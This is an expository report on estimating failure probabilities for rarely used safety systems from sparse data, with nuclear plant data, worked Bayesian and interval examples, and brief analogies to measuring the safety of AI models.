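# Estimating the safety of one-of-a-kind, rarely used systems from few data

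## Why a single, rarely used system is hard to measure

Reliability engineers usually estimate how often equipment fails by counting the failures of many similar machines over many years and dividing by the number of times those machines had to work. This method requires many copies or frequent use, and some of the systems whose failure would matter most have neither. A nuclear plant's emergency equipment stands idle nearly all the time. A newly released AI model has no service history, and its developer may replace it within months. Such systems often have no recorded failures, and the statistical problem is to work out what zero failures, or one, can show about how likely the system is to fail.

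### Demands, rates and probabilities

A *demand* is an occasion, real or in a test, when the system must perform its safety function. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. That chance depends on the *operational profile*, the distribution of situations or inputs the system meets in actual use. For example, a valve that opens reliably at test pressure may stick at accident pressure.

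Equipment that has to keep running needs a second measure, the failure rate per hour. Emergency diesel generators, for example, must both start and keep running. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, pooled the records of US commercial nuclear plants, mostly from 2006 to 2020. The diesels failed to start 136 times in 61,363 demands, a probability of about 0.0022 per demand. After the early period of running, they failed 155 times in 137,584 hours, a rate of about 0.0011 per hour. If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of failing during a run of t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. At the diesels' rate, the probability of failing during a 24-hour run is about 0.027, much higher than the probability of failing to start.

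Equipment can also fail while it is idle. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until he needs it. If a standby component seizes silently at a constant rate λ, and a test every τ hours leads to immediate repair, the component is out of order for about λτ/2 of the time, and that fraction is its probability of failure on demand. With one seizure per million hours and a yearly test, the probability is about 0.0044.

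Two models predict how many failures a record will contain. The binomial model is the one for tossing a heavily biased coin. If each of n demands fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The Poisson model covers events spread over time. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ during a time T, the expected number is μ = λT, and

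P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

When failures are rare, the binomial model and a Poisson model with mean μ = np give nearly the same probabilities, so analysts often use the Poisson model for demands as well. With 50 demands and p = 0.01, the chance of no failures is 0.605 under the binomial model and 0.607 under the Poisson. Both models assume that the chance of failure stays constant and that one failure does not make another more likely. Neither assumption is exactly true, because real equipment wears out and gets repaired.

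### What thousands of copies buy

Nuclear plants use thousands of motor-operated valves. Ma and colleagues counted 346 failures to open or close in 593,626 demands on 7,120 of them, or 0.00058 failures per demand. A fit that allows for differences between plants gives a mean of 0.00064. The same valves moved unintentionally 41 times in 1.6 billion valve-hours, or about once in 4,500 years of one valve's service.

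Each valve had on average about 83 demands and 0.05 failures in the fifteen years, so engineers can learn almost nothing from one valve's record alone. They understand it because they also have records for the other 7,119. With that much data, they can also detect changes over time. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) found a clear fall in the failure probability over the latest ten years for valves with 20 or fewer demands a year. Engineers can also be selective about which valves they use. Of the 7,907 valves in that study, 6,836 were in the low-demand class, and the industry average uses only that class because it resembles the valves in the regulator's risk models.

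The data of Ma and colleagues contain less evidence about other equipment. The last column gives the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution for the failure probability.

| Equipment and task | Copies | Demands | Failures | Mean probability of failure on demand | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated valve, open or close | 7,120 | 593,626 | 346 | 0.00064 | 0.00014 to 0.0014 |
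| Hydro turbine generator, start | 2 | 6,362 | 6 | 0.0010 | 0.00046 to 0.0018 |
| Station blackout generator, start | 5 | 625 | 14 | 0.029 | 0.0015 to 0.088 |
| Main steam safety valve, open | about 1,100 | 745 | 0 | 0.00067 | 0.0000026 to 0.0026 |

The motor-operated valve and the main steam safety valve, which relieves excess pressure in a steam line, have almost the same mean. But the range for the motor-operated valve spans a factor of ten, and much of that is real variation between plants. The range for the safety valve spans a factor of about a thousand, and it is nearly all ignorance. (The mean is above zero despite the clean record because the calculation starts from a vague prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure probability before the data come in.)

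A single, rarely used system is hard to measure because it has neither many copies nor frequent use to supply data. Frequent use can make up for having few copies. Two hydro generators, each starting about 200 times a year, provide enough data to estimate their failure probability to within a factor of four. There are over a thousand safety valves, but each is seldom needed, and the analysts counted only real demands, of which there were 745 in 33 years of operation.

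### A protection system with three components

An invented system small enough to compute by hand shows the difficulties. A dangerous event occurs once in a thousand years on average (0.001 a year), and a protection system must respond to it. The protection fails if component A fails, or if components B and C both fail. For example, A could be the only valve that lets cooling water in, and B and C could be two pumps, either of which is enough. A fails on demand with probability 0.001, and B and C with probability 0.01 each. In each observation period, tests place 50 demands on each component.

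Risk analysts describe such a system by its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the whole system down. Here there are two, {A} and {B, C}. The combination {A, B} also defeats the protection, but it is not minimal, since A's failure alone would do it. When failures are rare, adding the probabilities of the cut sets gives a very good approximation:

Probability that the protection fails = 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011

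Accident frequency = 0.001 a year × 0.0011 = 0.0000011 a year

That is one accident in about 900,000 years. The sum double-counts the cases where both cut sets fail at once, but the error is only one part in eleven thousand.

For a nuclear reactor, the corresponding total is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year in which the fuel in the reactor core overheats and is damaged. Analysts compute it the same way, but from far more cut sets and many kinds of dangerous event, such as the loss of outside power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains risk models of this kind for the country's operating plants, and the industry averages of Ma and colleagues are inputs to them. The Commission's Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) weights equipment failures by their effect on core damage frequency.

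Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is valid only if B and C fail independently. If a tenth of each pump's failures came from a shared cause, such as a batch of bad lubricant used in both, the chance of losing both would be about 0.0011. That is eleven times as high, and slightly above the chance of losing A. The example system has no shared causes, but real pairs of pumps often do.

### Three measures of importance

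A component's importance to the total depends on where it sits in the system and how often it fails. In *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory, Rausand warns that the literature does not define importance measures consistently, so the formulas should be stated explicitly. Let F be the accident frequency and q the component's probability of failure on demand.

*Birnbaum importance* is the change in accident frequency per unit change in q. Because F is a straight-line function of each q when the others stay fixed, this derivative equals a simple difference:

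Birnbaum = ∂F/∂q = F(component certain to fail) − F(component certain to work)

For A the difference is 0.001 × (1 − 0.0001), almost exactly 0.001 a year. For B it is about 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, because B's failure matters only when C has also failed. Rausand defines the measure for the probability of system failure, so we multiply it by the frequency of the dangerous event to get a figure per year. A component's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own reliability, but B's does depend on C's. If C became ten times as likely to fail, B would become ten times as important.

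*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of total risk that comes from cut sets containing the component:

Fussell-Vesely = (summed frequency of the cut sets that contain the component) / F

A's cut set contributes 0.000001 of the 0.0000011 a year, a share of 0.91. B and C each have a share of 0.09. The three shares add up to more than one because B and C belong to the same cut set.

*Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which total risk rises if the component is certain to fail:

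Risk achievement worth = F(component certain to fail) / F

If A is certain to fail, every dangerous event becomes an accident, and the ratio is 0.001 / 0.0000011, or about 909. If B is certain to fail, the protection fails with probability 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, which is 10 times the normal 0.0011. Some authors subtract one from this ratio.

| Component | Probability of failure on demand | Birnbaum (per year) | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Expected failures in 50 demands |
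|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.91 | about 909 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.5 |

For rare failures, Fussell-Vesely importance is approximately Birnbaum importance times q, divided by F. It therefore depends on how often the component fails, while Birnbaum importance does not. A ranks first on all three measures here, but the measures can rank components differently. If A's failure probability were 0.00001, its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop to 0.09, far below the 0.91 for B and C, while its risk achievement worth would rise to about 9,000. Such a component contributes little to present risk because it rarely fails, but losing it would still be a disaster.

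### Too few failures, and one component that swamps the rest

Rausand sensibly suggests starting with rough estimates, computing each component's Birnbaum importance, and then focusing data collection on the components that score highest. In the worked system, component A scores highest, but it also fails least often and so yields the least information.

With 50 demands in an observation period, A has a 95% chance of showing no failure. If A became ten times worse, with a failure probability of 0.01, the accident frequency would rise about ninefold, to 0.0000101 a year, but the chance of seeing no failure in 50 demands would still be 61%. Even if A has not deteriorated, it fails at least once in about one period in twenty, and a single failure in 50 demands gives an estimated failure probability of 0.02, twenty times the true value. The relative error of a simple count is roughly one over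 the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For A, that means 100,000 demands, or 2,000 observation periods. Real accidents, at one in 900,000 years, are too rare to provide an estimate.

Better data would remove that uncertainty, but a dominant component would still hide changes in the others. Suppose we knew the accident frequency exactly. If B's failure probability doubled to 0.02, the total would rise by 9%, from 0.0000011 to 0.0000012 a year. An increase in A's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0011 would produce the same rise, so we could not tell from the total whether the pump had become twice as likely to fail or the valve had barely changed. This is a case of *masking*, in which one component's much larger contribution, or its good record, hides a change in another.

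Both problems are harder for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. MIRI's engineer observes that his old profession usually had years of operating history and detailed causal models of its plants, whereas AI developers have benchmarks. His essay is an opinion piece, and he thinks catastrophe is very likely, but this observation does not depend on that view. A popular model answers an enormous number of requests, but most of them make no demand on its safety function. Its running copies also share the same weights (the numerical values that training produces), so an input that defeats one copy will tend to defeat the others, which makes the copies closer to one motor-operated valve than to 7,120 of them.

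A single component can dominate the risk in AI safeguards, as it can in the pumps and valve. A model's trained refusals and a separate filter on its output resemble B and C, since a harmful answer has to get past both. The security that prevents theft of the weights resembles A, because a thief could run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. If theft accounted for most of the risk, even a large improvement in the filter would barely reduce the total risk.

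## Deciding what counts as a demand, a failure and the same system

The figure of 50 demands per period in the worked system depends on what was counted as a demand. When a record holds no failures or one, a different decision about what to count can change the estimate severalfold, so analysts need to make these decisions before they calculate anything.

### Tests and real demands

The dangerous event in the worked example occurs once in a thousand years, so practically all of the system's demands are tests. Whether tests can substitute for real demands depends partly on how often real demands occur. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems, classifies systems by this frequency. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a low-demand function responds to a dangerous state or event no more than about once a year, and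 a high-demand function responds more often. A continuous function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. An emergency shutdown valve is typically low-demand, and an interlock that stops a machine whenever a worker opens the guard is high-demand.

Engineers rate low-demand functions by their average probability of failure on demand and other functions by their dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists the ranges for the standard's four safety integrity levels. Level 2, for example, covers probabilities of failure from 0.001 up to 0.01 per demand, or from 0.0000001 up to 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour. The protection system in the worked example, at 0.0011 per demand, would fall within level 2.

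The standby component from the previous section shows why there are two measures. It seizes once per million hours, a yearly test reveals the fault, and its probability of failure on demand is 0.0044. With one real demand every ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0044, or 0.00044 a year. With a demand every hour, the same multiplication gives 38 accidents a year, which is impossible for a component that seizes once in 114 years. Each seizure would cause an accident at the next demand, within the hour, so the yearly test hardly matters and the accident rate equals the seizure rate, about 0.009 a year.

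Tests supply nearly all the data for low-demand systems, but their timing can bias the estimated probability of failure. At a yearly test, the component has had a full year to seize and has a 0.0088 probability of being seized. It is half as likely to be seized when a real demand comes at a random moment, so counting the yearly tests as demands makes the estimate too high. A repeat test straight after a repair has almost no chance of finding a new seizure, so counting it as another demand lowers the estimate.

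Some faults don't show up in tests. The reliability handbook from SINTEF (2010), a Norwegian research institute, has a separate category for "test independent failures". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came across similar faults in 2002 and 2003, when it tried out the Mitigating Systems Performance Index at 20 reactor units. The NRC's 2005 report, *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, describes an emergency diesel at the Surry plant with failed piston rings, which would have stopped it from running as long as an accident required. Workers found the damage when they took the engine apart. At Prairie Island, the equipment that flushes the pumps' cooling and lubrication supply had no safety-grade source of power, which a test with normal power available would not reveal. The index excludes such conditions and leaves them to inspectors.

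Suppose valve A had a fault of this kind that made it stick at accident pressure with an extra probability of 0.001. Its true failure probability would be 0.002, and the accident frequency would nearly double, from 0.0000011 to 0.0000021 a year. Tests at normal pressure would still give an estimate of about 0.001, however many were run. It is therefore reasonable to pool tests with real demands only for failures that a test can trigger, and to estimate the rest separately.

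### Which failures count

If a diesel fails to start but an operator gets it going two minutes later, whether that counts as a failure depends on how long the plant can wait. The NRC initially used two definitions at once. For many of the index's baseline rates, it multiplied the failure rate by the chance that operators could not restore the equipment, which ranged from 0.083 to 0.88 and averaged about 0.5. But it told plants to report every failure, including those that operators could fix from the control room within minutes. This mismatch alone would make a typical plant look about twice as bad as the baseline. Either definition works, but the baseline and the current count must use the same one.

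The failure count also depends on where the equipment's boundary is drawn. When the NRC reviewed the events behind the old rates, it found that up to 20% of the failures to start, and for some components every failure to run, lay outside the index's component boundaries. These questions take a long time to settle. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) includes a ruling, effective from 2012, that the pump supplying a diesel with fuel oil counts as part of the diesel.

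Analysts must also classify each failure. In the first hour of running, standby equipment in general fails at about 15 times its later hourly rate, and emergency diesels at nearly four times theirs, so the NRC treats the two periods separately. When the NRC applied a proposed cap on the weight of a single failure, the Salem 1 unit's index was just under the alarm level after four diesel failures in one quarter. Three of the four happened in the first hour, and if one of those had happened later, the index would have crossed the alarm level even with the cap.

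An AI model with an output filter raises the same problem. If the model writes a harmful answer and the filter blocks it, the model has failed but the system has not. A developer who records only the answers that reach users cannot tell how often the model fails, or how often harmful answers would reach users if the filter stopped working.

### Whether the trials resemble use and are independent

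*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's methods for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In one illustration, three sensors watch for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car does not brake is 0.000011 per encounter. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

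The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors being independent, which Werling and colleagues assume as a first step because a camera, a lidar and a radar work differently. It also depends on the encounters being representative, which means they must follow the operational profile, with realistic shares of darkness, rain and children.

Test sets for AI models often depart from the profile because developers want to see failures. Suppose a model fails on 2% of deliberate attacks and 0.01% of ordinary requests. A test set made up half of attacks would give a failure rate of about 1%. If attacks make up one request in a thousand in actual use, the rate is about 0.012%, some 80 times lower. Only the second rate describes the model in use, and it holds only while attacks stay that rare.

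Trials can also repeat one another. A thousand camera frames of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Giving a model the same prompt a thousand times measures how often it fails on that prompt, but gives very little evidence about other prompts.

### How long a record stays valid

The MSPI uses only the latest 12 quarters of data. The NRC assumes that reliability changes over time, so it drops anything older and starts each new calculation from the same prior. This keeps the estimate current, but three years is a short time to observe equipment that rarely fails. A steam-driven pump at Millstone 2 failed once in 52 starts during the trial, a rate of 0.019, about twice the industry's 0.009. The NRC argued that the pump was nonetheless normal because its previous failure had been in 1989, well outside the window. I think the argument is fair, but it suggests that the window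 excludes evidence analysts still want.

A fixed window also keeps counting failures after their cause has been repaired. Salem's four failures in the third quarter of 2002 would stay in the count until the middle of 2005, even if the plant had corrected the cause within a week.

For AI models, a window measured in quarters could easily span several versions. Retraining, a new filter, new tools or new standing instructions can each change how a model fails. The cautious rule is to start a new record after any change that could affect failures, and to carry old data over only with an argument for why they still apply. Data from an unchanged model also need a time limit, because users may find new ways around its safeguards, which would change the operational profile.

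### Counting errors at 20 reactor units

The plants in the NRC trial made many mistakes even though they had written rules. One plant seems to have entered a single failure in every quarter for three years, so it was counted twelve times. Another appears to have recorded the same diesel failures under two headings. Some plants entered the combined demands on several similar components as the figure for each one, and the spreadsheet then added those figures together. With four components at 50 demands each, 200 demands would become 800. The NRC's corrections included reducing pump failures at Salem 1 from 17 to zero and running hours at Millstone 3 from 8,080 to 80.8.

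Some baselines were also wrong. One diesel at Hope Creek had a baseline of 9.6% of the time out of service, compared with 1.1% to 1.6% for the other three. The NRC suspected that an unusually long outage had fallen in the baseline period. With a baseline that high, the diesel's availability could get much worse before anybody noticed.

The NRC also compared the plants' figures with an industry database. For diesel starts, the totals agreed well, but the figures for individual units did not. The plants reported 7 failures in 2,533 demands overall, and the database had 7 in 2,650. For Surry 2, the plant reported 1 failure in 158 demands, but the database had 3 in 49, a rate about ten times as high. This is partly because the plant included a diesel shared by Surry's two units and the database left it out. Errors like these tend to cancel in a total over 20 units, which can't happen with a one-of-a-kind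 system.

In Appendix K of its report, the NRC worked out how far such errors could move the index. The index approximates the change in core damage frequency, and its first alarm level is an increase of one core damage event per million years.

| Error | Largest effect on the index (millionths a year) |
|---|---|
| Leaving one valve out of the monitoring | 0.042 |
| Overstating demands or running hours by 20% | 0.23 |
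| Overstating demands or running hours by 100% | 0.75 |
| Missing one failure | 3.9 |

The first three figures are 95th percentiles from simulations, for the worst-affected equipment. For the last figure, the NRC added one failure to the actual record of each of 408 combinations of equipment and failure type. In 8% of them, the added failure moved the index by more than the alarm level. The NRC's proposed changes to the formula reduced the largest effect to 3.3 but left the share at 8%.

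Missing a failure usually distorts the estimate more than miscounting demands, because there are so few failures. If pump B fails once in 50 demands, the simple estimate of its failure probability is 0.02. Doubling the demands by mistake halves the estimate to 0.01, while missing the failure reduces it to zero. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the failures first.

The NRC also tested its baseline failure rates against the plants' totals. The old rates were supposed to represent 1995 to 1997 but came from data going back to the 1970s, and they predicted 176.9 failures for the number of demands and hours in the trial. The revised rates, from 1999 to 2001, predicted 83.5, and the plants had 72. The standard deviation of such a count is about 9, so chance could easily account for the gap between 83.5 and 72, but not for the gap between 176.9 and 72. Under the old rates, a plant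 whose equipment failed at twice the typical rate would have looked better than normal.

This check is weaker than it looks, though, because the revised rates came from a database that covered the same plants over nearly the same years, so a rough match was likely. The total also hides large errors in both directions. Standby electric pumps failed to start about a quarter as often as the revised rate predicted. Diesel-driven pumps failed while running 24 times as often as predicted, although that figure is based on very few failures.

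### Queries, conversations, agent runs and hours

Each attempt to open a valve is an obvious unit of exposure, because the valve either opens or it doesn't. For AI models, exposure can be counted in several units. A query, which is one call to the model, suits a filter that judges each output by itself. A conversation suits harms that a user can work towards over several turns, since each reply depends on the ones before it. In an agent run, the model carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and the run is a sensible unit when one bad step, such as deleting a database, ruins the whole task. Hours suit a monitor that has to watch all the time, like a continuous function in IEC 61508.

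The choice of what to count can decide whether a new version looks safer than the old one. Suppose users bring the same 100 jobs to two versions of a coding agent, with one conversation per job. The old version needs four runs per job, each taking two hours and 100 queries. The new version finishes each job in one run of four hours and 800 queries. Each version produces 12 harmful outputs, four in each of three runs from different conversations.

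| Unit | Old version | New version | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per query | 12 / 40,000 = 0.0003 | 12 / 80,000 = 0.00015 | Half |
| Bad conversations per conversation | 3 / 100 = 0.03 | 3 / 100 = 0.03 | None |
| Bad runs per agent run | 3 / 400 = 0.0075 | 3 / 100 = 0.03 | Four times |
| Bad runs per hour | 3 / 800 = 0.00375 | 3 / 400 = 0.0075 | Twice |

The conversation is the right unit here for a user who wants a job done, and by that measure the new version is as safe as the old one. But a developer who reported only the failure rate per query could claim to have halved the risk.

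An analyst also cannot safely convert one rate into another afterwards. If harmful outputs were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.0003 per query, about 3% of 100-query runs would contain at least one. Only 0.75% of the old version's runs did, because its harmful outputs came in groups of four. The log therefore has to record which run and which conversation each output came from.

None of these rates is a probability of failure on demand, because most queries are not demands. If only 400 of the old version's 40,000 queries could have led to harm, and 12 did, the probability of failure on demand would be 12 / 400, or 0.03, which is a hundred times the rate per query. To calculate this, a developer has to count the dangerous queries that the model handled safely, which are much harder to find in a log than the failures.

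## Estimating a failure probability from no failures or very few

Suppose component A, whose true failure probability in the worked system is 0.001, doesn't fail in any of its 50 test demands. If an analyst who doesn't know the true value estimates it from that record, the usual methods give answers between zero and 0.058. Most of the spread comes from assumptions the analyst makes before seeing any data.

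### The observed fraction and the exact interval

The simplest estimate is the observed fraction, k/n. For A it is zero, which is not credible. Putting zero into the system formula leaves only the two pumps' contribution, so the estimated accident frequency is 0.0000001 a year instead of the true 0.0000011. A single failure in the 50 demands would raise the estimate to 0.0000201 a year, 18 times the true figure. With 50 demands, the fraction can't take any value between 0 and 0.02, where A's true failure probability lies.

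An interval shows how much the record leaves open. The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson, a standard choice for binomial data, keeps every value of p that would not make the observed count too improbable. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. For no failures that chance is (1 − p)^n, so the bound follows directly:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

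With n = 50, the bound is 0.058. A component that fails about once in 17 demands would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing 50 demands without a failure, as A did. Lowering the bound to A's true failure probability of 0.001 would take about 3,000 demands without a failure.

If A fails once in 50 trials, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.091, the solution of (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.05. Many published intervals are two-sided, with the 5% split between the ends, which raises the upper end. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.071 for no failures and from 0.0005 to 0.106 for one, so a report has to state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

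The 95% means that if analysts computed such bounds from many records, the bound would fall below the true value at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that A's failure probability is below 0.058, because that claim would require a prior. The exact method also tends to set the bound higher than necessary, since failures come in whole numbers. For A, the bound can never fall below the true value of 0.001, because the lowest upper bound that 50 demands can give is 0.058.

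### The rule of three

Taking logarithms of the zero-failure equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. For A's 50 demands, the rule gives 0.060. It always overestimates p slightly more as n gets smaller, so it errs on the cautious side. For 30 demands it gives 0.100, compared with an exact value of 0.095, and for 10 it gives 0.30, compared with 0.26.

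For equipment that has to keep running, the same argument with the Poisson model gives an upper bound of 3/T on the hourly failure rate after T hours without a failure. For a diesel generator that has run 1,000 hours without failing, the bound is 0.003 per hour, roughly three times the industry average of 0.0011.

The rule's upper bound depends only on n, the number of trials without a failure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.018, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.0015. The bound would be the same whether the new agent was almost identical to the old one or an untried chemical.

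### Updating a beta distribution

Bayesian methods take such background knowledge into account through the prior. The usual prior for a failure probability is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). It is popular because updating it takes only addition. After k failures in n demands, the posterior is another beta distribution:

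Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record with a failures and b successes, although a and b need not be whole numbers. The table applies three common priors to A's 50 demands. Under the uniform prior, all values of p are equally likely. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. The constrained noninformative prior is also vague, but the analyst fixes its mean, here at 0.001.

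| Prior | a, b | Mean after 0 failures | 95th percentile | Mean after 1 failure | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.090 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.076 |
| Constrained, mean 0.001 | 0.4985, 498 | 0.00091 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 0.0071 |

After a clean record, the three posterior means are 1.9%, 0.98% and 0.09%, a twentyfold range from identical data. The reason becomes clear when the posterior mean is written as a weighted average:

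Posterior mean = w × (prior mean) + (1 − w) × (k/n), where w = (a + b)/(a + b + n)

With no failures, k/n is zero and the second term vanishes, so the estimate is the prior mean times its weight. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 0.5 and a weight of 1/51, which gives an estimate of 0.0098. The constrained prior has a mean of 0.001 and a weight of 0.91, which gives 0.00091. One failure adds about 0.02 to the Jeffreys estimate and 0.0018 to the constrained one.

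The uniform and Jeffreys priors, both called noninformative, give nearly the same answer when there are many failures, but Winkler and colleagues show that their answers differ greatly when there are none. They varied a in a Beta(a, a) prior from 1 down towards 0, a range that includes both of these priors and approaches a third, Beta(0, 0). After ten trials without a failure, the 95th percentile of the posterior ranged from nearly zero to 0.238, depending on a. They conclude that such priors are not really noninformative here. Each prior in the range puts half its probability on failure probabilities above 0.5, which is implausible for a drug or a valve.

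### When every year is worse than average

*Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994) describes an analysis of the high-pressure coolant injection system, a standby system that pumps water into a boiling-water reactor when the water level is low. The client wanted to know whether the system's reliability had changed between 1987 and 1993. The analysts divided failure into six modes, estimated each one's probability separately with a Jeffreys prior, and combined the results. Using pooled data from all seven years, they estimated the system's failure probability at 0.058.

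When the calculation is repeated for each year separately, every year comes out worse than the pooled figure. Atwood calls this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. The Jeffreys prior pulls each of the six estimates towards 0.5, and the pull is strongest when there are few data. 1993 looked like the worst year because the system had only two real demands. The injection valve opened both times, but the Jeffreys estimate of its failure probability for that year is 0.5/3, or 0.17, compared with 0.025 over the seven years.

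The system in the worked example has the same problem. If A, B and C all go through a period without a failure, Jeffreys priors give an estimated failure probability for the protection system of 0.0098 + 0.0098², or 0.0099. This is nine times the true value of 0.0011.

### A vague prior with a fixed mean

The constrained noninformative prior is meant to remove this pull towards one half and leave everything else vague. *Constrained Noninformative Priors in Risk Assessment* (Atwood, 1996) defines it as a generalisation of the Jeffreys prior.

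An estimate of a failure probability p varies less when p is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. On the scale φ = arcsin √p, the estimate varies by about the same amount everywhere, so a change of a given size is about equally easy to detect wherever it occurs. A flat distribution over φ is therefore a natural way to express ignorance. Converted back to p, it becomes the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the same effect as having already seen half a failure in one trial.

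The constrained version looks for the distribution over φ that is as flat as possible while the mean of p stays at a chosen value p₀. "Flat" here means having the greatest entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The answer is the Jeffreys density multiplied by an exponential:

density proportional to e^(bp) × p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

The constant b determines the mean of the distribution and is unrelated to the b of the beta distribution. For a mean of 0.001, it is −500.5, so the density falls very steeply as p grows. This form is awkward to update, so Atwood replaces it with a beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a mean of 0.001, the beta parameters are 0.4985 and 498. He compared the upper percentiles of the two distributions and judged the differences small enough to ignore.

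When the mean p₀ is small, the prior's first parameter is close to 0.5, so the prior has about the same effect as seeing half a failure in 1/(2p₀) demands. A prior with a mean of 0.001 is equivalent to about 500 imaginary demands, ten times A's real record. A prior with a higher mean carries much less weight. The Millstone 2 pump failed once in 52 starts, a rate of 0.019. A constrained prior with the industry's mean of 0.009 is equivalent to about 54 demands, so the pump's posterior mean is 0.014, halfway between the industry's mean and the pump's own rate.

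So the prior is vague about how far p might be from the mean, but it assumes a particular mean, and the lower that mean is, the harder it is for data to correct. An analyst who chose a mean of 0.0001 for A would add about 5,000 imaginary demands, and one failure in 50 real demands would then raise the estimate only to 0.0003. Decades of industry data can justify the mean for a valve, but the developer of a new AI model has no such data, so a constrained prior with an optimistic mean would mostly reproduce the developer's own guess.

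In the reactor study, Atwood took each mean from the pooled record. The yearly estimates were then close to the pooled figure, with wider intervals, and 1993 went from the worst year to one of the better ones. This method counts the same failures twice, because the pooled record already contains each year's data. Atwood also notes that a prior should allow for uncertainty in an estimated mean, but he leaves out that adjustment.

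The NRC adopted the constrained prior for the MSPI, with the industry average as its mean, after an earlier study had compared it with two alternatives. The observed fraction was so noisy that it often indicated a decline that had not happened. A prior based on the spread of long-term averages across the industry gave too little weight to large changes and could miss them. The constrained prior fell between the two, but the NRC concedes that it still produces a significant number of false indications, and that the estimate for very reliable equipment moves far only after several failures.

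### Why the constrained prior resists surprising data

*Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) examines how far this resistance goes. (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment, the kind of risk analysis used for reactors.) Its example is a pump with a mean failure probability of 0.001 and 50 demands, so the numbers apply directly to component A. If the pump failed on 25 of those 50 demands, the obvious estimate would be about 0.5, which is the posterior mean the Jeffreys prior gives. The constrained prior gives only about 0.05.

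The cause is the prior's thin upper tail. Under the prior, the probability that p exceeds 0.01 is only about one in a thousand, and the density falls steeply beyond that point. Each failure adds 1/548.5 to the posterior mean, whether it is the first or the 25th.

Kelly and colleagues compared three alternatives. The first is a mixture of two beta distributions, one for a pump in a good state and one for a degraded pump. They gave the degraded state a prior probability of 1% and a mean failure probability of 0.01, ten times the overall average. Updating changes both distributions and the probability that the pump is degraded. With their parameters, that probability goes from 1% to 0.7% after no failures, 6% after one, 24% after two, 57% after three and 84% after four.

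The other two alternatives describe the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], instead of p. The logistic-normal prior gives the log-odds a normal distribution. The logistic-Cauchy prior gives them a Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetric with one peak but has much heavier tails. A 2003 NRC handbook on parameter estimation had already suggested the logistic-normal as a substitute for the beta distribution.

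The next table gives the posterior means for all five priors, calculated from the parameters in the comparison.

| Prior | 0 failures in 50 | 1 failure | 2 failures | 10 failures | 25 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.00091 | 0.0027 | 0.0046 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Mixture | 0.00088 | 0.0031 | 0.0074 | 0.058 | 0.13 |
| Logistic-normal | 0.00089 | 0.0034 | 0.0093 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Logistic-Cauchy | 0.0011 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
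| Jeffreys | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

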